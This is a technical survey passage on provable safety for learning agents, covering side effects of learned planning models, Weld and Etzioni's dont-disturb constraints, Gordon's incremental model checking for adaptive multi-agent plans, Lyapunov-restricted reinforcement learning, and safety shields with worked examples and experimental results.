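The records must also be accurate. If a sensor wrongly records the key as absent even once while the robot is holding it, the learner permanently drops a real precondition. Juba and colleagues believe their method could handle random errors if every fact had the same error rate or the learner knew each rate, but the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the world is also random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they think a safe model may be impossible to learn.

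The assumption that future problems resemble the records is less critical, because only coverage depends on it. If the hospital switches to night deliveries, the robot may find fewer plans, but those it finds will still work as long as the doors and locks behave as before. If the records come from a planner that could solve only easy problems, the bound applies only to problems that planner could have solved.

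### Damage that the goal does not mention

A plan from a safe model reaches its goal, but it may also have side effects that nobody wanted. For example, a robot whose goal is to have linen in Ward B may leave the store room unlocked. The model predicts this correctly, and the planner accepts the plan because the goal does not require the door to be locked.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that learned models make such omissions more likely. Someone who writes a model by hand has to think about the part of the world it describes, and usually develops the goal at the same time. With a learned model, the person setting the goal may not know which facts the model contains or exactly what they refer to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small". Untrained users may also expect the planner to follow ordinary social norms without being told.

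A safe model offers a partial answer for facts that the records do contain. In their work on conditional effects, Mordoch and colleagues point out that a planner can enforce further safety rules, which will then hold when the agent acts. If the hospital adds the rule that the store room must be locked at the end of every delivery, a plan that satisfies the rule in the model also satisfies it in reality. This connects the method to constraint safety, but somebody still has to think of the rule.

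A planner can avoid some side effects without a specific rule by changing as few facts as possible, but this treats harmless changes, such as moving a trolley, the same as harmful ones. Klassen and colleagues, who wrote the 2022 paper on this threat, had also tested planners that try to preserve other agents' ability to reach their own goals. In one example, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory and blocks the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The truck can reach the factory and leave the animals a way through by cleaning up a few patches of oil. The researchers wrote the model for this example by hand and included the oil in it.

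None of these methods can avoid damage that the model cannot represent. If the records contain nothing about oil, the learner can produce a model that is safe by Stern and Juba's definition and still send the truck through the animals' habitat. Klassen and colleagues therefore recommend learning more of each action's effects than a particular goal requires. Another option is to offer the user several different plans, since a person who knows about the leak may reject the harmful one. However, this takes more human effort than some applications allow.

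## Checking the plan again after every change: Gordon's adaptive agents

A safe action model lets a planner predict that a delivery will leave the store room unlocked, but the planner will avoid this only if someone has given it a rule about the door. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out how a planner could obey such rules while it builds a plan. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must never injure people or stand by while people come to harm. Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms" and argued that before people release autonomous agents into the world, they need a credible way to make the agents obey Asimov's law without too much computation.

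In both of their opening examples, the agent achieves its goal. A construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

### Rules that outrank the goal

Weld and Etzioni gave the planner two kinds of instruction. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that no action may make false, such as "every file is either still on the disk or backed up on tape". It overrides the goal, so the agent must refuse an order that it can carry out only by breaking the constraint. A "restore" constraint lets the agent break a condition temporarily, as long as it restores the condition by the end. For example, an agent might uncompress some files to search them and then compress them again. The goal overrides a "restore" constraint, so the agent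 may leave the condition broken if the order requires it.

The agent is responsible only for changes it makes. If a private file is already readable by everyone when the agent starts, the agent does not have to protect it. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies every "dont-disturb" constraint, so these constraints can never contradict one another.

Before the planner adds an action to a plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect would break a constraint, the planner has four options:

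- ignore the conflict, if the effect was already true at the start
- prevent the circumstances in which the action has that effect
- add a step that makes the effect harmless
- reject the action and look for another

In the disk example, the file exists at the start and the delete command always removes it, so only the last two options are left. The planner must either back up the file first or free the space in some other way.

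Each comparison is quick, but the effect on the whole search is hard to predict. Rejecting actions removes branches, which may speed up planning, but it may also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or forever if there is none. The method also assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the starting situation, that nobody else changes the world, and that every action has predictable effects.

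*Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2001) was one response to the call. Another came from Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who extended the problem to agents that learn. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon wanted agents to be adaptive, predictable and timely at once. These demands conflict. Gordon noted that even Soar's simple chunking could make an agent substantially harder to predict. A proof can make the agent predictable again, but proofs take time, and an agent in the field may have to act quickly. Gordon's agents therefore start with a plan already proved to obey certain rules, and they recheck it each time they change it. Most of the paper is about making the recheck fast or unnecessary.

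### Two rovers and a lander

Each of Gordon's agents has a plan in the form of a finite-state automaton, which is a limited number of states and the transitions between them. A state stands for a subtask, such as collecting samples, and permits certain actions. The next state depends on which action the agent takes and on what it sees other agents do. The plan continues indefinitely instead of ending at a goal. It doesn't specify how the agent chooses among the permitted actions, so a proof has to cover every choice.

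In the paper's main example, a spacecraft has landed on another planet with two rovers. The far rover collects samples and data and hands them to a relay rover. The relay rover takes them to the lander, which transmits data to Earth. At every step, each rover takes one action and so does the lander. The lander follows this plan:

| Lander's state | Lander's action | Next state if the relay rover receives | Next state if the relay rover delivers |
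|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | transmit | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Transmitting | pause | Pausing | Transmitting |
| Receiving | receive | Transmitting | Receiving |
| Pausing | pause | Receiving | Transmitting |

Gordon considered two kinds of rule, which the paper calls properties. An invariance property requires that something never happens. In the example, the relay rover must never deliver while the lander transmits, because the lander would be receiving new data while sending old data. A response property requires that one event is always eventually followed by another. In the example, whenever the far rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive.

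### How model checking tests the plan

Both properties depend on what several agents do together, so one agent's plan is not enough to verify them. A program called a model checker first combines the three plans into a joint plan. Each joint state is made up of one state for each agent. The rovers have two states each and the lander has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. There are also 12 joint actions.

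Suppose the far rover is in its collecting state, the relay rover in its receiving state and the lander in its transmitting state. The far rover delivers, the relay rover receives and the lander transmits. Both rovers then move to their delivering states, and the lander moves to its receiving state, where it can only receive. The relay rover's delivery therefore cannot coincide with a transmission, and the lander receives on the next step.

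This is only one step from one possible starting state. Model checking follows every permitted joint action from every starting state, marks each joint state it reaches, and continues until it finds no new ones. To test the invariance property, it checks whether any of the marked states permits the forbidden combination of actions.

To check the response property, the model checker searches for loops. The plan has finitely many states, so a run that never ends must keep returning to some of them. A delivery can therefore go unanswered forever only if, after it, the agents can enter a loop in which the lander never receives. The joint plan passed Gordon's model checker on both properties. When a plan fails, the program returns a sequence of actions that breaks the property.

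Gordon doubted that most readers could work out the answer by looking at diagrams of the three plans, small as they are.

### Changes that need no new check

Gordon's agents learn by evolution, making small random changes to their plans and keeping the ones that work well. Each transition in a plan has a condition, the set of actions that lead the agent along it. A change can add or delete a transition, or narrow or widen a condition. It can also move part of a condition from one transition to another, so that the same action leads somewhere else.

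Deleting or narrowing a transition preserves every property a plan has. Let L(S) be the set of all endless sequences of actions that plan S permits. The plan has a property if every sequence in L(S) has it. These changes can remove sequences but cannot add any, so the new plan S′ satisfies L(S′) ⊆ L(S), and every sequence it permits has the property. This holds for plans of any size, so the agent can make these changes immediately.

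The result also holds for response properties. Deleting a transition between a delivery and its receipt removes every sequence that used the transition, including the delivery that came before it. In the remaining sequences, the lander already received after every delivery. However, this argument covers only endless sequences, and an agent that delivers and then gets stuck does not produce one. Gordon therefore assumes that the learner never leaves a gap in the plan, so that a next state is always defined whatever the other agents do.

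If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the lander can delete "transmit" from its plan without checking anything. Both properties still hold, although no data will reach Earth.

One weakness of this guarantee is that a plan permitting no sequences has every property, because it contains nothing that could break one. Gordon therefore wanted the learner to check that at least one sequence survives each change, and was still developing a fast way to do this. Even a plan that passes this check can be as unhelpful as the hospital robot that stays on its charger. If the far rover collects forever and never delivers, it still meets the requirement that every delivery is eventually received, because it makes none.

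A stricter property could require the far rover to keep delivering. If the original plan guaranteed this, the same proof shows that any deletion that leaves at least one sequence would preserve the guarantee. So deletions can remove only useful behavior that nobody specified and proved beforehand.

Adding or widening a transition can create new sequences, including ones that contain a forbidden action, so the old proof no longer covers the plan. Moving a condition from one transition to another can preserve some properties and break others. Suppose a hospital robot can pick up a load in its "store room" state, which takes it to a "corridor" state, where it delivers the load. After learning, picking up a load leads back to "store room" instead. The robot gains no new actions, so every invariance property still holds. But it can now pick up load after load without delivering any, which breaks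 the rule that a delivery must follow every pick-up.

In general, an invariance property depends only on which actions the agent can ever reach, not on their order. Moving a condition to an existing transition, or to a loop back to the same state, makes no new action reachable. Moving it to a new transition may let the agent reach a part of the plan that it could not reach before.

| Change to a single plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
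|---|---|---|
| Delete or narrow a transition | preserved | preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing transition, or to a loop back to the same state | preserved | may break |
| Move a condition to a new transition leading to another state | may break | may break |
| Add or widen a transition | may break | may break |

### When each agent learns separately

The table applies to a single agent, or to a team that shares one joint plan. In the example, the lander has the most computing power, so it could maintain the joint plan and send copies to the rovers. If each agent changes its own plan instead, only deleting and narrowing are still guaranteed to be safe.

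A joint transition is possible only where the conditions in all the individual plans overlap. If one agent widens a condition, it can create an overlap and so add a transition to the joint plan. Deleting or narrowing can only shrink the overlaps.

In Gordon's example, a lander learns to stay in its transmitting state whenever it would previously have moved to its receiving state. In the lander's own plan, this only redirects an action into a loop, which the table lists as safe for invariance properties. In the joint plan, however, it breaks both properties. Starting from the same situation as before, the relay rover moves to its delivering state while the lander remains in its transmitting state. The relay rover can now only deliver, and the lander may transmit at the same moment, which is the forbidden combination. The relay rover also stays in its delivering state as long as the lander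 transmits, and the lander stays in its transmitting state as long as the relay rover delivers. They can repeat this forever, so the lander may never receive what the far rover delivered.

Gordon also described a real case of a local change with distant effects. In 1991, New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, and the telephone company AT&T tried to help by putting its generators on the local grid. This caused an overload that cut off AT&T's own power. Its regional network failed, and the failure spread to other systems, including air traffic control. People made that change, but Gordon expected software agents to make more and more such decisions.

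### Rechecking only what changed

For every other kind of change, the agent has to check the plan again. Checking takes almost no time with 12 joint states, but the number of joint states is found by multiplying together the number of states in each agent's plan. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and ten such agents have about 34 million billion.

Gordon, now Diana Spears, explained the solution, called incremental reverification, in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Suppose a plan tells a rover to move from location 3 to location 4 if the path is clear and the ground is level, and learning changes the 4 to a 6. Only a tiny part of the plan has changed, so the agent should need to recheck just that part and whatever depends on it.

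The recheck relies on the old plan having had the property. If the agent changes what happens after one action in one state, everything before that action stays the same, so the recheck starts from the reachable joint states that contain the changed state. It follows only the changed action at the first step, then searches as usual. Gordon showed that this finds every new violation of an invariance or response property. In the worst case it saves no time, because the changed action may lead to all the other states.

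When an agent widens a transition in a single plan, an even simpler test is enough. The transition still leads to the same state, so the only change is that the agent may now take a new action to get there. For an invariance property, the agent checks whether that action is forbidden, and the answer is always right.

For the response property, the test checks which actions the transition already allowed. If at least one was not a receipt by the lander, the agents could already take the transition without a receipt and every delivery was still answered, so the new action is safe unless it is itself a delivery. If all the old actions were receipts, some earlier delivery may have depended on them, so the new action must be a receipt too. The test never approves an unsafe change, but it sometimes rejects a safe one.

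### The half-billion-fold speedup

Gordon timed these methods on random plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states per agent and 12 joint actions. Each average comes from 30 runs, six for each of five properties. These are the results with 45 states, including the time needed to update the joint plan:

| Change | Property | Full recheck (s) | Fastest incremental recheck (s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
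| Redirect an action, separate plans | invariance | 0.40 | less than 0.002 | over 200 |
| Redirect an action, separate plans | response | 0.77 | 0.09 | about 8 |
| Widen a condition, joint plan | invariance | 0.21 | 0.000002 | about 100,000 |
| Widen a condition, joint plan | response | 2,871 | 0.000006 | about 500 million |

Much of the largest speedup, a factor of 500 million, seems to come from the time the full recheck spent listing violations. In that experiment, the full recheck took about 48 minutes and found more than 12,500 violations per run on average, each of which required its own search. The quick test only classifies a change as acceptable or one to avoid, without looking for violations. When Gordon's agents redirected actions instead, none of the changes happened to cause a violation, and a full recheck of plans of the same size took less than a second. The more general incremental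 method, which also lists violations, was only about 16% faster than the full recheck, and that difference could be due to chance.

The quick test also produced many false alarms, which made up a third of its predictions with 25 states and half with 45. Gordon considered this acceptable because an agent could test a long series of other changes in the time that one full recheck takes. This works if one of the other changes is just as useful. But the test rejects every widening that permits a new kind of trigger, such as a new way for the far rover to deliver, so an agent that needs such a widening will never get it approved this way. Gordon's alternative was to run the slower search only when the quick test rejects a change, which keeps the speedup for every change it approves.

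The test plans were also unlike those of a real mission. Gordon removed every action that would have required a response, so that each plan had the response property at the start. The experiments compare the methods on plans of this size but don't measure how often a working robot would benefit. They do show that the recheck is necessary, because random widenings broke an invariance property in 6 of 30 runs with 25 states and in 2 of 30 runs with 45 states.

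### When the check fails

After a failed check, an agent can undo the change and try another, or keep the change and repair the plan some other way. Gordon left repair to future work. Undoing the change always preserves the stated properties, since the old plan had them, but the problem that prompted the change remains. For example, a rover that rejects every adaptation to a broken wheel will still obey its rules but may be unable to move.

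People also have to write the properties in advance, and Gordon acknowledged that much work remained on turning Asimov's laws into properties that a program can check. "Never harm a human", for example, is harder to state than "never delete a user's file". The method could not handle probabilities or deadlines, so the lander satisfies "eventually receive" even if it receives a year after the delivery, when the samples may be worthless. Passing the check guarantees only the properties that were checked. The new plan may still collect fewer samples than the old one or take longer to deliver them, so the method provides constraint safety but no performance safety.

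Size is the other obstacle. By 2000, researchers had checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states using techniques that do not list every state, but nobody had designed those techniques for systems that learn. In the interview with MIRI, Spears said that formal methods had always been hard to scale to complex real problems, and increasingly preferred checking behaviour as it happens. Agents can also block unsafe actions at run time, but Gordon had pointed out in 2000 that the rest of the plan may not work well without the blocked action. Spears considered self-repair the most important open topic, and recommended a simple controller that recovers from disturbances automatically, with a separate monitor above it for cases that need strict guarantees.

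### Repairing rules and testing them again

*Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) describes how to repair agents whose behaviour consists of a finite list of rules. Explicit tests diagnose what went wrong. Each type of failure has a predefined edit, which adds a rule, deletes one or changes the order of priority. The edited agent must then pass new simulation runs that were not used in the repair.

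Garrone tried this on a simulated business that manages its stock with limited money. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could repair them. Some edits helped, but the procedure rejected them because they broke a threshold or a safety limit. In one case, Garrone had removed a rule that smoothed order sizes, which made orders swing up and down, and the procedure repaired this with a single edit. This is probably an easy case, since one edit can put back a rule that someone has just removed. Unlike model checking, testing on new simulation runs can miss rare failures. But the procedure doesn't need a complete model of the agent's world, and it reports explicitly when one edit cannot repair a failure.

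Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, combine repair with model checking that accounts for chance. In their main test, an agent on a grid must visit three goals in order while an obstacle patrols part of the map. Each move has a 70% chance of going in the intended direction, a 15% chance of slipping left and a 15% chance of slipping right. The agent must have at least an 80% chance of reaching each goal and at least a 70% chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way there.

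A large language model writes the agent's rules. Before each run, the system builds a model of the new map and checks whether the current rules meet every requirement on it. If they do, the system keeps them. Otherwise it searches for a stored set of rules that passes, and if it finds none, it has the language model write a new set. In one example, the current rules gave a 79.3% chance of reaching the second goal before the third, below the required 80%. The new rules raised this to 82.2%.

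When a new set of rules fails, the system gives the language model feedback on where and why. One early version had only an 18.7% chance of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal. The feedback identified a position where the rules allowed only a downward move, although the agent could slip from there into the obstacle. The language model then added a condition that excluded such risky moves wherever that rule applied. This feedback is much more specific than Gordon's advice to avoid a change, and it gives the language model a basis for choosing between repairs.

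The rules may permit several actions in the same situation, and the model checker can check the case in which the agent always picks the worst one. If the requirements hold in that case, they hold for any controller that takes only permitted actions. This applies Gordon's argument about deletions to probabilities, because choosing among permitted actions only removes actions from the plan.

On grid worlds, the language models' rules passed the check on about 90% of new maps, compared with at most 77% for rules and policies from other methods. Checking a stored set of rules was 15 to 103 times faster than computing a new controller for the map. If even the newly written rules fail, the system postpones the run by default, so it stays within its limits but handles fewer maps. The guarantee holds only if the model of the grid world has the right chance of slipping.

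Incremental rechecking also helps agents that design software and hardware. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) describes an agent that refines a design step by step and records which proofs depend on which assumptions. After a change, it repeats only the affected proofs. On a five-step design for matrix multiplication, this reduced the number of queries to the proof program from 92 to 27 and made checking about 2.5 times faster. This speedup is far below half a billion, but it is measured against a full check that does the same job. The method is sound only if the record of dependencies is complete, because a missing link could leave an outdated proof in place.

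Gordon's list of safe changes has a counterpart for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights instead of a readable plan. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) calculates a region of weights within which the network is certain to keep a stated behaviour, so learning can change the weights inside that region without another check. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning, so that an agent learning a new task keeps its safety guarantee for the original one. The fastest way to calculate such regions gives increasingly loose bounds as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region and limits what the agent can learn. Tighter methods need more computation. For changes outside the region, the agent has to verify the network again, and according to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), systematic methods for reusing earlier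 verification work on neural networks are still limited.

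## Letting the agent learn only among safe actions: Lyapunov control and shields

Gordon's agents may change their plans in any way, so they must check many of the changes before using them. An engineer can avoid these checks by enforcing the limit outside the learner. If the agent can carry out only safe actions, nothing it learns about choosing among them can break the limit. This design is popular in reinforcement learning.

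### Learning from rewards

At each step, a reinforcement learner observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. The usual model is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The learner does not know these probabilities. It looks for a policy that maximises the expected return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

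One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the agent replaces the estimate with

Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × [highest estimate in s′] − Q(s, a))

where α sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate is 10, the reward is −1, the highest estimate in the new state is 20, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (−1 + 18 − 10) = 10.7.

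The agent can correct its estimates only for actions it tries, so it has to explore, often by choosing a random action in 5% or 10% of steps. A penalty for breaking a rule therefore has no effect until the agent has broken the rule, and even then it may not stop the agent from breaking it again. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to visit checkpoints near a gravity well, with a strong penalty for crashing into it. The trained agent crashed in 99.2% of its runs because the frequent rewards outweighed the penalty.

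### A quantity that every action lowers

Perkins and Barto designed the agent's actions to be safe using Lyapunov functions, which Aleksandr Lyapunov developed in the late 19th century to study the stability of physical systems. A Lyapunov function L gives every state outside a target set a positive number. In their design, every action available to the agent must either take the system into the target set or lower L by at least a fixed amount Δ.

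The system then reaches the target within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up, from any starting state s. Otherwise, L would fall to zero or below outside the target, where it is always positive. The proof does not depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds whether the agent is half-trained, well trained or acting at random.

Suppose the hospital robot has to return to its charger, and L is the length of corridor still to travel. If every available controller reduces L by at least 2 metres per step, a robot that starts 30 metres away arrives within 15 steps and is never more than 30 metres from the charger. It can learn which controller is fastest in each corridor. But it can never learn to use a lift 5 metres in the wrong direction, even if the lift would save time.

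The guarantee is weaker when the outcomes of actions depend on chance. If L has an upper limit and each step has at least probability p of lowering it by Δ, then n such decreases in a row are enough to reach the target, where n is the upper limit divided by Δ, rounded up. The probability that the system has not arrived after m blocks of n steps is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ. With p = 0.5 and n = 3, this bound is about 7% after 60 steps. The system eventually arrives with probability 1, but no fixed number of steps guarantees arrival.

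### Swinging up a pendulum

In Perkins and Barto's main test, the agent had to bring a simulated pendulum from hanging to upright as quickly as possible. The motor was too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. In their units, the pendulum has energy 0 when it hangs still and 2 when it stands upright, so L is 2 minus the energy.

The restricted agent could choose only between two controllers that push the pendulum in its direction of motion, which adds energy. One pushed roughly twice as hard as the other. Once the energy reached 2, the motor switched off and the pendulum rose to the top by itself. Switching off the motor also capped the energy, which could prevent damage in a real machine.

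The researchers compared this agent with three others that had more freedom. Each agent learned over 20,000 trials, in which it chose a random controller 10% of the time. A test trial without random choices followed each one. These are averages over 25 runs, with every trial cut off at 900 seconds:

| Available controllers | First ten tests that reached the top | Time in first ten tests (s) | Time in last 1,000 tests (s) | Time in last 1,000 learning trials (s) |
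|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push with the motion only | 100% | 25.4 | 21.0 | 21.2 |
| Push with the motion, or steadily left or right | 96% | 70.7 | 19.8 | 21.0 |
| Push steadily left or right, motor off at energy 2 | 82% | 222 | 19.5 | 21.4 |
| Push steadily left or right, or balance near the top | 50% | 584 | 18.7 | 22.3 |

The restricted agent never took longer than 35.2 seconds in a trial, while each of the others ran out of time in at least one test. The second agent had the same two safe controllers but did not have to use them, so offering safe actions without requiring them did not prevent timeouts.

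After training, the restricted agent took about 12% longer than the least restricted one. Energy rises slowly while the pendulum is changing direction, so briefly pushing against the motion to turn the pendulum around sooner saves time. The restriction forbids this push because it temporarily lowers the energy.

But in the last column, where the agents were still making random choices, the restricted agent was faster than the freest one even at the end, because a random choice among safe controllers does little harm. This comparison is more relevant for an agent that never stops exploring.

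A simulated robot arm with three joints gave similar results. Each trial received a penalty that combined the arm's distance from its target with the effort of its motors. In early tests, the average penalty was 445 with the restriction and 2,219 without it. In the final tests, the averages were 320 with the restriction and 284 without it, but in the last learning trials they were 353 and 442. The highest penalty in any test was 2,412 with the restriction and 244,510 without it.

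The designer must find a suitable L, which is often difficult. The method suits tasks such as steering a system to a target, holding it there or following a path. Perkins and Barto also assumed that the designer knows how the system behaves, and acknowledged that the agent could then simply learn in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless.

Lyapunov and barrier functions are now the most common way to certify that a controller is stable, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025). Some agents learn their own Lyapunov function, but this takes a lot of data because they can use only experience from their current policy. The method in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs less data because it also learns from other policies' experience, and the paper reports better performance on a simulated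 pendulum and a four-rotor drone. A learned function is only an estimate, so the original proof applies only if someone verifies that the function falls at every step.

### A shield for a water tank

Many safety rules have no quantity that every safe action lowers. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a more general method, a shield that blocks or replaces any action after which the agent could no longer be sure of keeping a safety rule. A program computes the shield in advance from the rule and a rough model of the environment.

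Their smallest example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the inlet valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn when to fill the tank so that the heater uses as little energy as possible. It is not told how energy use depends on the water level, and the shield works without that information.

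A state for the shield consists of the water level, the valve's setting and how long the valve has had that setting. The program treats the problem as a game in which the agent chooses the setting and an opponent chooses the flows. It must find the safe set, which contains every state from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. It starts with all the states that obey the rule now, then repeatedly removes any state in which every permitted action could lead outside the set, until no such states remain.

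Suppose the program measures the level in whole litres and must keep it between 1 and 99. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres could rise to 100, so the program removes that state. It must then remove 96 litres with two seconds to go, because the next second could bring the tank to 98 litres with one second to go.

At 94 litres with the valve closed, opening it could lead to 96 litres with two seconds of filling left. The shield therefore blocks opening, but the 94-litre state stays in the safe set because the agent can leave the valve closed. At 93 litres, the agent may open the valve, since three seconds of filling bring the level to 99 at most.

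The same reasoning gives the permitted actions for every level, once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds:

| Valve now | Level (litres) | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | open it |
| Closed | 2 to 93 | open it or leave it closed |
| Closed | 94 to 99 | leave it closed |
| Open | 1 to 3 | leave it open |
| Open | 4 to 97 | close it or leave it open |
| Open | 98 or 99 | close it |

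The agent may not close the valve when the level is below 4 litres, because the level could fall by 3 litres before the agent can reopen the valve. At most levels, the shield leaves the agent free to learn.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice, or it can check each choice and replace an unsafe one. The second arrangement works even if the agent has no information about the shield, but the shield must stay in place after training. If the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres and receives the reward for the safe action that replaced it, it may learn that opening the valve is a good choice at that level.

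### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that an agent with a shield never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. The agent starts in the safe set, and each permitted action keeps it there for every response the model allows. As with Lyapunov control, the proof does not depend on the learning algorithm.

They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some world that fits the model, the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. The shield and its environment together form another Markov decision process, so learning algorithms that find the best policy in such processes still find the best policy the shield permits.

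The model needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the environment might do. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can raise the level to 102, and the tank overflows even though the shield worked as designed. A faulty level sensor could also cause an overflow.

The computation also counts it as a win for the agent whenever the environment does something the model rules out, because the shield's guarantee doesn't cover that case. After such an event, the shield therefore stops blocking any actions. An engineer would probably want it to raise an alarm or switch to a cautious backup instead.

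### Effects on violations, speed and reward

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four kinds of task. Computing each of the reported shields took two seconds or less.

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit places in order without hitting walls or another robot, or, in one of the worlds, staying too long on a bomb. Only agents without a shield had negative total rewards. Shielded agents also tended to learn faster.
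- A simulated car with a shield never hit a wall while learning to drive around a block. Without the shield, it learned more slowly and was still crashing at the end.
- In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented a submarine from running out of oxygen and from surfacing too early. The agent learned as well as it did without the shield.
- In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones needed much less time.

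The agent learned faster in the grid worlds partly because of how it used the shield's corrections. It ranked three actions, and the shield carried out the first safe one. If all three were unsafe, the agent could update its estimates for four actions after a single step. In the larger grid, only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked choices found the best path.

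*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that shielded agents in grid worlds with lava reached high rewards early with few violations. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

These results may make shields look better than they are. In most of these tasks, breaking the rule also lost the agent reward, so the shield mainly blocked actions that a good policy would avoid anyway. When breaking the rule brings more reward, the agent has to give up some of that reward to stay safe. In another of Brorholt and colleagues' tests, an agent chose between a safe road and a risky road with higher rewards. Without a shield, it earned 9.57 on average and came to harm in 40.1% of runs. With a shield, it was never harmed but earned 5.12.

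### The size of the computation

The tank's game has 602 states. Three such tanks sharing a pump would have about 218 million joint states (602³), and the program may have to go through them many times. Alshiekh and colleagues reduce the problem by modelling only what matters for the rule, so their shield could ignore the tank's heater and most of the Seaquest screen. This doesn't help when the rule involves many things at once.

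Large shields are also hard to review. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers usually store a shield as a large table that doesn't show the reasons for the shield's decisions. The paper instead explains a shield through a series of small decision trees. The first tree might show that a vehicle is in a critical situation because an obstacle is 3 to 10 metres away, and the next that the vehicle has to brake because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, but they don't make the shield easier to compute.

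A program can also compute the shield during operation, only for the situations that arise. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) considers agents whose cameras narrow the current state to a set of possibilities. There are about a thousand such sets with 10 possible states and about a million with 20. A shield covering all of them would soon become too large, but the agent may encounter only a few.

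Computing a shield at the last moment can be dangerous, though, if the agent has to wait for it. An ordinary shield would need to be completely recomputed whenever the safety rules changed while the agent was working. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) present a shield that covers a whole family of possible rules in advance and adapts when the actual rule becomes known.

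### Allowing a little risk

A strict shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. If a robot may slip on any floor, this can rule out almost every useful action. Probabilistic shields therefore allow actions with a small risk, such as a 5% chance of a collision.

Many of these shields check each action separately, so small risks can add up. Three actions that each carry a 10% risk together carry a risk of 27.1% (1 − 0.9³). A short lookahead causes a similar problem. Brorholt and colleagues' shield was supposed to keep the risk below 5%, but with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it let the agent take the risky road as if there were no shield. Most of the danger lay further along the road, and the agent could not turn back. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the shield blocked the road at the start.

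Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that once a rule allows some risk, no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that respects it. Suppose the hospital sends its robot to the east wing or the west wing with equal probability. Each wing has a shortcut with a 10% chance of a collision, and the overall limit is 5%. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one wing has a 5% risk, whichever wing that is. A shield that allows both of these policies must allow both shortcuts, so it also allows a robot that takes the shortcut in either wing, with a 10% risk. The shield cannot distinguish between these robots because it observes only the wing the robot is in.

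Heck and colleagues solve this with a shield that allows as much as it can without exceeding the limit. It could allow the eastern shortcut and always block the western one, or the reverse. They build the shield while the agent works, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. After each run, the shield goes through the choices it blocked and permits each one that keeps the worst-case risk within the limit.

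The shield must not change its rules until the run is over. If it changed them during the run, it would permit the eastern shortcut when the robot was in the east and the western one when it was in the west, and the risk would be 10% again.

Several shields were tested with an agent that pursued reward and ignored safety. The table gives the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed and the resulting risk of a violation. The strict shield reduced the risk to zero in every case.

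| Task | Limit on risk | Strict shield: choices allowed | Older probabilistic shield: choices allowed (risk) | Shield built during operation: choices allowed (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 20% | 2.0% | 73.5% (12.5%) | 93.6% (12.5%) |
| Battery management | 5% | 77.1% | 100% (47.9%) | 83.9% (4.7%) |
| Drone delivery, small map | 20% | 20.7% | 100% (24.0%) | 53.8% (16.0%) |
| Drone delivery, large map | 20% | 16.0% | 91.5% (13.9%) | 73.3% (19.7%) |

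In the battery task, the older shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit almost tenfold. But on the large drone map, it allowed more than the new shield and still stayed within the limit, though without a guarantee. The new shield also helps little if the agent rarely repeats itself. When a drone acted at random on the small map, the new shield allowed no more than the strict one.

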